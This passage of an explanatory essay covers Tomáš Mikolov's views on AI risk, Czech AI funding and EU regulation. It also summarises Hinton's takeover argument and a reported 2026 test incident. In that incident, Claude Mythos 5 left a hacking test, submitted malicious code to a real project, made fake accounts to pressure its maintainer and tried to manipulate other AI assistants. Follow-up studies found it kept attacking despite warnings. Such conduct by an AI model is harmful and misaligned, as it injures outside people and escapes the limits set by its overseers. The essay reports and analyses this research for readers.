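Krutský doesn't report that Mikolov endorsed the rest of Sutton's philosophy. In a talk before their conversation, Sutton called intelligence the most powerful phenomenon in the universe and described superintelligent machines as humanity's offspring and nobler successors. He wanted many AI agents with different goals to cooperate for mutual benefit, and compared calls for central control of AI to calls for restricting free speech. In 2018 Mikolov had hoped that AI would make people smarter, which is different from welcoming their replacement.

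An audience member asked whose "brain children" researchers were creating, given that some cultures play little part in AI development. Sutton answered that more intelligent agents would be more objective, no matter who made them. Mikolov responded with a rhetorical question about the purpose of life.

Sutton and Mikolov differed mainly in emphasis on how machines should learn. Sutton preferred reinforcement learning and said that today's methods would soon bring diminishing returns. He considered supervised learning very limiting because someone has to choose the training data, which introduces bias. Mikolov thought supervised learning might still be a necessary part of any system based on reinforcement learning or evolution. Krutský presents this as a point of agreement.

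Mikolov's position fits later developments well. Companies typically train a model to predict text first, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems. The second stage would be extremely slow without the first, because a model that generates random text almost never produces a correct answer to reward.

### Hinton's case

Hinton's argument rests on how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence, not on Terminators. Sara Brown's 2023 article *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he changed his mind about this comparison, partly because digital systems can share knowledge so quickly. A thousand copies of a neural network can each learn from different data and then combine the changes to their weights, so every copy benefits from what the others learned. People have to pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and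 writing. Hinton concluded that machines might become more intelligent than people much sooner than he had expected.

He then considers what happens when people give such a machine a goal and let it choose the steps. More control over its surroundings would help with almost any goal, so it might try to gain control even without malice. People would then have to restrain something more intelligent than themselves, and Hinton sees few precedents for that. One is a baby's influence over its mother. In a 2025 TMTPost interview, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he suggested giving AI something like a mother's concern for her child.

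Hinton doesn't say that disaster is certain. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reported that he compares AI to a cute tiger cub, which should worry its owner unless the owner knows it won't turn on them. He has put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20%, and admits that this is a guess. Even a rough estimate of that size would defeat Mikolov's 2018 argument in the example above, where AI's own risk had to stay below about 5%. Hinton also disputes the ranking of dangers. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, reported that he called AI a bigger threat than climate change and said of AI that "it's not at all clear what you should do".

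The weakest part of his case is the inference that intelligence leads to a struggle for control. Tigers evolved to hunt, but developers choose what to train an AI to do and can test it before release. A sceptic can reasonably say that a well-trained system would accept limits on how it pursues its goals.

Other pioneers are divided. In *Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI*, Bojić (2025) analysed long interviews with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Bengio shares much of Hinton's concern, but LeCun, who founded the Facebook laboratory where Mikolov later worked, does not.

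### A test that reached real people

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about whether AI systems accept such limits. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and had turned off the safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

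In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted the code, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated, so the incident could have been an honest mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the situation without internet access. During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person, then either let the model carry on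 or asked it directly about the attack.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every observed run, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. They concluded that its reasoning was probably biased towards whatever would let it finish the task. For example, it often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too.

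Other models behaved in similar ways. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The figure was 8% or less for the other six models, and two of them never did so. (GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real setting.)

This is a serious problem for the smartphone comparison. Social networks can do a lot of harm by promoting whatever keeps people looking at the screen, but a smartphone doesn't plan to deceive a particular stranger to finish a job, and it normally stops when its owner tells it to. Mikolov made the comparison in 2023, when chatbots mostly answered questions and rarely worked alone for long. He is not known to have commented on the 2026 incidents.

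The incident is much weaker evidence about human extinction. It supports one step in Hinton's argument, that a system can choose harmful means to an ordinary goal without malice. But Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably biased towards completing its task, and they didn't find that it had a goal of gaining power or surviving. The task was hacking, and the experiments don't show whether models would behave this way in other kinds of work. Overpowering humanity would also take far more than an attack on one software project.

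Newer Claude models attacked far less often, so better training might fix the problem. But those models also suspected more often that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, rather than the harm an attack would do. A more capable model with the same faults would face fewer of these obstacles.

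## What does he say about Czech and European funding and regulation?

Since returning to Prague, Mikolov has complained most consistently about funding. In 2023 he told The Recursive that he wanted to create a research group in the Czech Republic for fundamental problems in AI and to build a local AI company. He said he had found plenty of smart and motivated people for both, but that public funding of AI research was "almost non-existent".

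### Talent without money

Mikolov rated Czech students, researchers and engineers as highly as those elsewhere in Europe, and said the country had world-famous groups in computer vision, speech recognition and language processing. He expected the country to lose many of them if the "catastrophic" lack of funding continued. He said other governments were investing heavily in AI, while the Czech Republic had "all kinds of small initiatives, plans, presentations". He thought the country had so far led Eastern Europe in AI research, but that Poland and Bulgaria were about to overtake it because their governments took AI seriously.

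Taken literally, "almost non-existent" is an exaggeration, because RICAIP, the centre that funded Mikolov's post, received tens of millions of euros of EU and Czech public money. But RICAIP works on industrial automation, so its budget doesn't show that the state would pay for the basic research he wanted to do.

It's hard to say exactly how much the Czech state spent on AI research in 2022 and 2023, because official statistics sort research budgets by purpose, such as health or energy, and have no category for AI. The whole state research budget was roughly CZK 40 billion a year.

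The comparison with Bulgaria is easier to check. In 2022 INSAIT, an AI and computer science institute, opened in Sofia in partnership with the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. The Bulgarian government promised it almost $100 million over ten years. That is about $10 million (CZK 220 million) a year, or about half a percent of the Czech research budget. Bulgaria, a poorer country, had made a commitment that the Czech Republic could easily have afforded. This supports Mikolov's complaint that the Czech government wasn't treating AI as a priority, although one institute's budget doesn't show what each country spends in total.

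Lenka Kučerová, speaking as director of prg.ai, an association that promotes AI in Prague, made the same complaint. She told CNN Prima News that the government systematically fails to fund AI, despite its strategies and declarations. According to the same report, the country also has too few private companies that can invest heavily in AI. Kučerová and Mikolov both speak for people who would benefit from more funding, so her agreement only weakly confirms his complaint.

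Mikolov's other remarks about money are mostly known secondhand. In June 2022 the news site iDNES interviewed him and Pavel Kordík, a computer scientist at the Czech Technical University. The version that circulates in English is a single sentence written by GPT-3, an early large language model, which the Czech AI developer Tyl (2022) posted in *And now, a post from AI*. According to that sentence, Mikolov believes Prague must invest more in AI to compete with other European cities. That sounds like him, but GPT-3 could easily have mixed up the two men or simplified what they said.

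In his description of his January 2024 podcast, which CIIRC shared, Strakatý writes that Europe and the Czech Republic are "tragically lagging behind" and that Mikolov is "rather disappointed" after coming home to do science. When Mikolov accepted a Czech AI award that November, he said funding was still insufficient and called for changes in education and in support for science, according to CIIRC's *Tomáš Mikolov received the AI Award 2024 for his long-term contribution* (2024).

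While discussing computing power with Rich Sutton in 2024, Mikolov also complained that Europe had too little funding compared with the United States and China, according to *Tomáš Mikolov in a conversation with Rich Sutton*. Sutton hoped this would improve and compared Prague's AI community to the one in Alberta, the Canadian province where he works. Alberta is an encouraging example for Mikolov because in 2017 the Canadian government put C$125 million into a national AI strategy built around three institutes, one of them in Alberta's capital, Edmonton.

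### Five years without a major grant

Mikolov had a poor experience with Czech funders, receiving no significant grant in his five years at CIIRC. According to CIIRC CTU, the institute's scientific director, Vladimír Mařík, called the evaluation of Mikolov's projects "amateurish and unqualified" and said that bureaucrats who don't understand the field increasingly make the decisions. In its summary of a Lupa.cz article, CIIRC CTU says that the AI researchers Michal Pěchouček and Josef Šivic had similar experiences, and that people from outside a field often judge its grant applications.

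Neither of the institute's statements includes a reply from a funder. Without the reviews, it's impossible to tell whether the evaluators misunderstood Mikolov's proposals or understood them and preferred others. Luck may also have played a part. If a good proposal has a one-in-four chance of success, a researcher who submits one each year has about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of being rejected five times in a row.

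His research topic probably didn't help. Mikolov had said in 2020 that nobody knew how to make a complex system grow into general AI, and a competent but cautious reviewer could reject such a project. But neural language models also looked unpromising when he began working on them in Brno, at a public Czech university. A funder that only backs projects with predictable results will miss ideas like that. Setting aside some money for risky projects, and accepting that most will fail, would deal with this better than finding reviewers who know more about AI.

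Mikolov had warned about losing talent, and Czech academia then lost him to BottleCap AI, which had private investors. His case didn't quite match his warning. He had wanted to build a local AI company all along, so the lack of grants may not have been his only reason for leaving.

### The institute he wanted to copy

Mikolov's main proposal was a national AI institute that would do excellent basic research, offer up-to-date teaching, support start-ups and help turn research into products. He said the country needed more experts in commercialisation, which he believed drove Silicon Valley's success. He called IDEAS NCBR in Warsaw promising and wanted to "replicate" it in the Czech Republic.

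IDEAS NCBR was a company owned by Poland's National Centre for Research and Development, a state funding agency. In 2024 the company replaced its founding head, the computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, after a competition for the post, and many researchers protested. The government then created a new state research institute, also called IDEAS, and Sankowski took charge of it in 2025.

The Polish government thought the institute worth rebuilding, so this doesn't refute Mikolov's proposal, but it shows a risk he didn't mention. A national institute concentrates money and good researchers in one place, so a single disputed appointment can endanger both. A Czech version would need rules that protect its management from the government of the day. It would also need competent people to choose its research, and CIIRC says the Czech grant system lacks such people.

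The closest Czech equivalent is the National Artificial Intelligence Center, which opened on 23 April 2026 with six universities and dozens of companies from energy, healthcare and security. Pěchouček, now rector of the Czech Technical University, said in an interview published by CTU (2026) that its main purpose was to let Czech businesses benefit from the universities' expertise. He also argued that every place highly competitive in AI has grown up around cutting-edge science.

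The center therefore meets Mikolov's demand for closer links between universities and industry, but it may not meet his demand for basic research. A company that joins to improve its power grid or hospital software has little reason to pay for even a good ten-year study of emergence.

Mikolov also proposed a fast study programme devoted entirely to AI. He considered Czech technical universities good but too rigid to train as many specialists as industry needed. As evidence, he said some students he supervised had heard only one basic lecture on natural language processing (getting computers to work with human language) in five years of study.

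That example is striking, but it doesn't describe the whole country. Charles University, also in Prague, has long offered a master's specialisation in language technologies. Since 2020 prg.ai has run a joint programme that lets students take AI courses at several Prague faculties. These options help students who already know they want to work on AI more than they help working programmers who need to retrain quickly. Mikolov's proposal could have been useful to those programmers.

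### What Czech policy has done since

The Czech government has been much more active since Mikolov's interview, but mainly in computing power and the use of AI rather than basic research. In October 2025 the EU chose a Czech bid for an "AI factory", a supercomputing centre that also helps companies and researchers use it. The factory is in Ostrava, according to the title of *prg.ai newsletter #61*.

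The country is also competing for a larger project, one of up to seven AI gigafactories that the European Commission wants to build. These are very large centres for developing and running AI. The Commission plans to use €10 billion of public money to attract at least €20 billion from private investors, according to e15's *Startuje soutěž o evropské AI gigafactory*. If seven are built, they would average about €4.3 billion each. The Czech candidate is a project by the company České Radiokomunikace in Zbraslav, on the edge of Prague.

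A gigafactory would give European researchers more computing power, which would address Mikolov's complaint to Sutton better than his complaint to The Recursive. A young scientist with an unusual idea also needs a salary and a few years to work on it, and Mikolov has called computing power secondary for researchers.

In autumn 2026, the search for the country's first head of AI also had little to do with research. The state IT enterprise NAKIT advertised the post, and whoever is hired will help move AI from pilot projects into everyday use across public administration, as Brejlová reports in *Stát hledá šéfa pro AI*. The government's AI commissioner, Lukáš Kačena, wants public offices to share support for this instead of each developing its own tools, according to Domácí Politika's *Kačena chce úřadům dát společné nástroje pro umělou inteligenci* (2026).

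Researchers may have more influence through the new Government Council for AI. Its members include Pěchouček, according to Brejlová's *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák*, so one of the scientists with experiences like Mikolov's can now advise the government directly. The industry ministry's AI committee discussed the council on 1 December 2026, along with two forthcoming support programmes, TREND and Technological Incubation 2.0, according to the ministry's account (Průmysl a obchod ČR, 2026). TREND has traditionally funded company research and the incubation scheme is for start-ups, so both fit Mikolov's call for more commercialisation.

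The Czech Technical University has introduced grants that come closer to what he lacked. Its Starting Grant offers CZK 4 million a year to young researchers with strong international experience who want to build their own group, according to *prg.ai newsletter #58*. A second scheme will give €1 million from private donors to ambitious projects by young researchers. Both schemes cover the whole university, so AI researchers have to compete with researchers in other fields. The second scheme's reliance on private donors is also consistent with Mikolov's complaint about public funding.

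### Rules that "protect us, not hurt us"

Mikolov has said much less about regulation than about funding. When The Recursive asked him about regulation in 2023, he said he didn't follow it closely because the plans kept changing and he didn't have the time. He added that some plans he had seen were "clearly prepared by non-experts" who hadn't consulted the AI community. He hoped the final rules would protect both Europe's technology industry and its citizens: "the regulations should protect us, not hurt us."

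A harsher version appeared a few months later in a January 2024 post, which Tyl links to in *Congratulations! The situation with AI in the Czech Republic isn't very good*. The post's headline attributes to Mikolov the claim that people who know nothing about the technology create AI regulation. In The Recursive he had criticised only some of the plans, so the headline is poor evidence that he thought this of all of them.

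He was right that the plans kept changing. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, had no special rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added such rules later. His complaint about consultation is harder to judge because he didn't say which plans he meant. The Commission did consult experts before it proposed the Act, though it may have ignored them. It set up a group of 52 experts, including AI researchers, and its public consultation drew more than 1,200 responses.

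Parts of the final law address his worry about harm to research. The Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research. The Commission's guidelines also spare many companies that modify other people's models, as BottleCap AI does, from the duties of a general-purpose model's provider. Those duties normally apply only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

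Small companies still have reason to worry about the cost. If checking the rules and writing the documents costs €500,000, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns €5 million a year, but 0.001% for one that earns €50 billion. According to České podcasty, Mikolov's debate with Mark Coeckelbergh included the question of how to understand large technology companies' calls for regulation. Many people suspect that these companies welcome rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

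The EU has partly accepted the complaint about cost. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus to simplify the Act and delay some of its requirements. The Czech Republic was still preparing its regulatory sandbox in December 2026. A sandbox lets companies test new AI systems under a regulator's supervision and get advice before they sell them, which is the kind of protection Mikolov asked for. The Czech Telecommunication Office has appointed someone to lead its new AI team, according to Sedlák's *Už víme, kdo bude dohlížet na regulaci umělé inteligence v Česku*.

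### Is talk of ethics futile without European companies?

Mikolov argues that Europe must have an AI industry before it can have much say in AI ethics. If American and Chinese companies dominate, he told The Recursive, "all talks about ethics will be futile". He didn't explain why, but presumably he meant that whoever builds the technology decides how it works. Europeans could debate what a good AI system should do, but they would have to use whatever foreign companies sold them.

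Europe can, however, regulate products it doesn't make, because the AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

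The Commission may soon use these powers against American companies. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the exemption that protects researchers like Mikolov would also protect the largest companies during some of their riskiest work.

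Mikolov has a point about the limits of regulation, though "futile" is too strong. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it can't force a company to offer one there. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-processing Llama model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The more Europe depends on foreign models, the more it loses when a company does this, and the harder it becomes to enforce strict rules.

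Even Mikolov's own company has this dependence, since it built ThinkingCap on a model from China's Alibaba. But the dependence doesn't rule out a European industry. When a foreign company releases a model's weights, a European start-up can change how the model behaves and keep using its copy, even if the foreign company later stops releasing the weights of new models.

Jan Hajič of Charles University coordinates OpenEuroLLM, a project in which more than 20 institutions are developing open language models for European languages. Pěchouček defended the project in the CTU interview, saying Europe needs its own key technologies to be resilient. Czech researchers are therefore leading part of the response to the threat that worried Mikolov most. But the project's budget is €37.4 million, less than €2 million per institution, which is far too little to compete with the leading American and Chinese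 companies.
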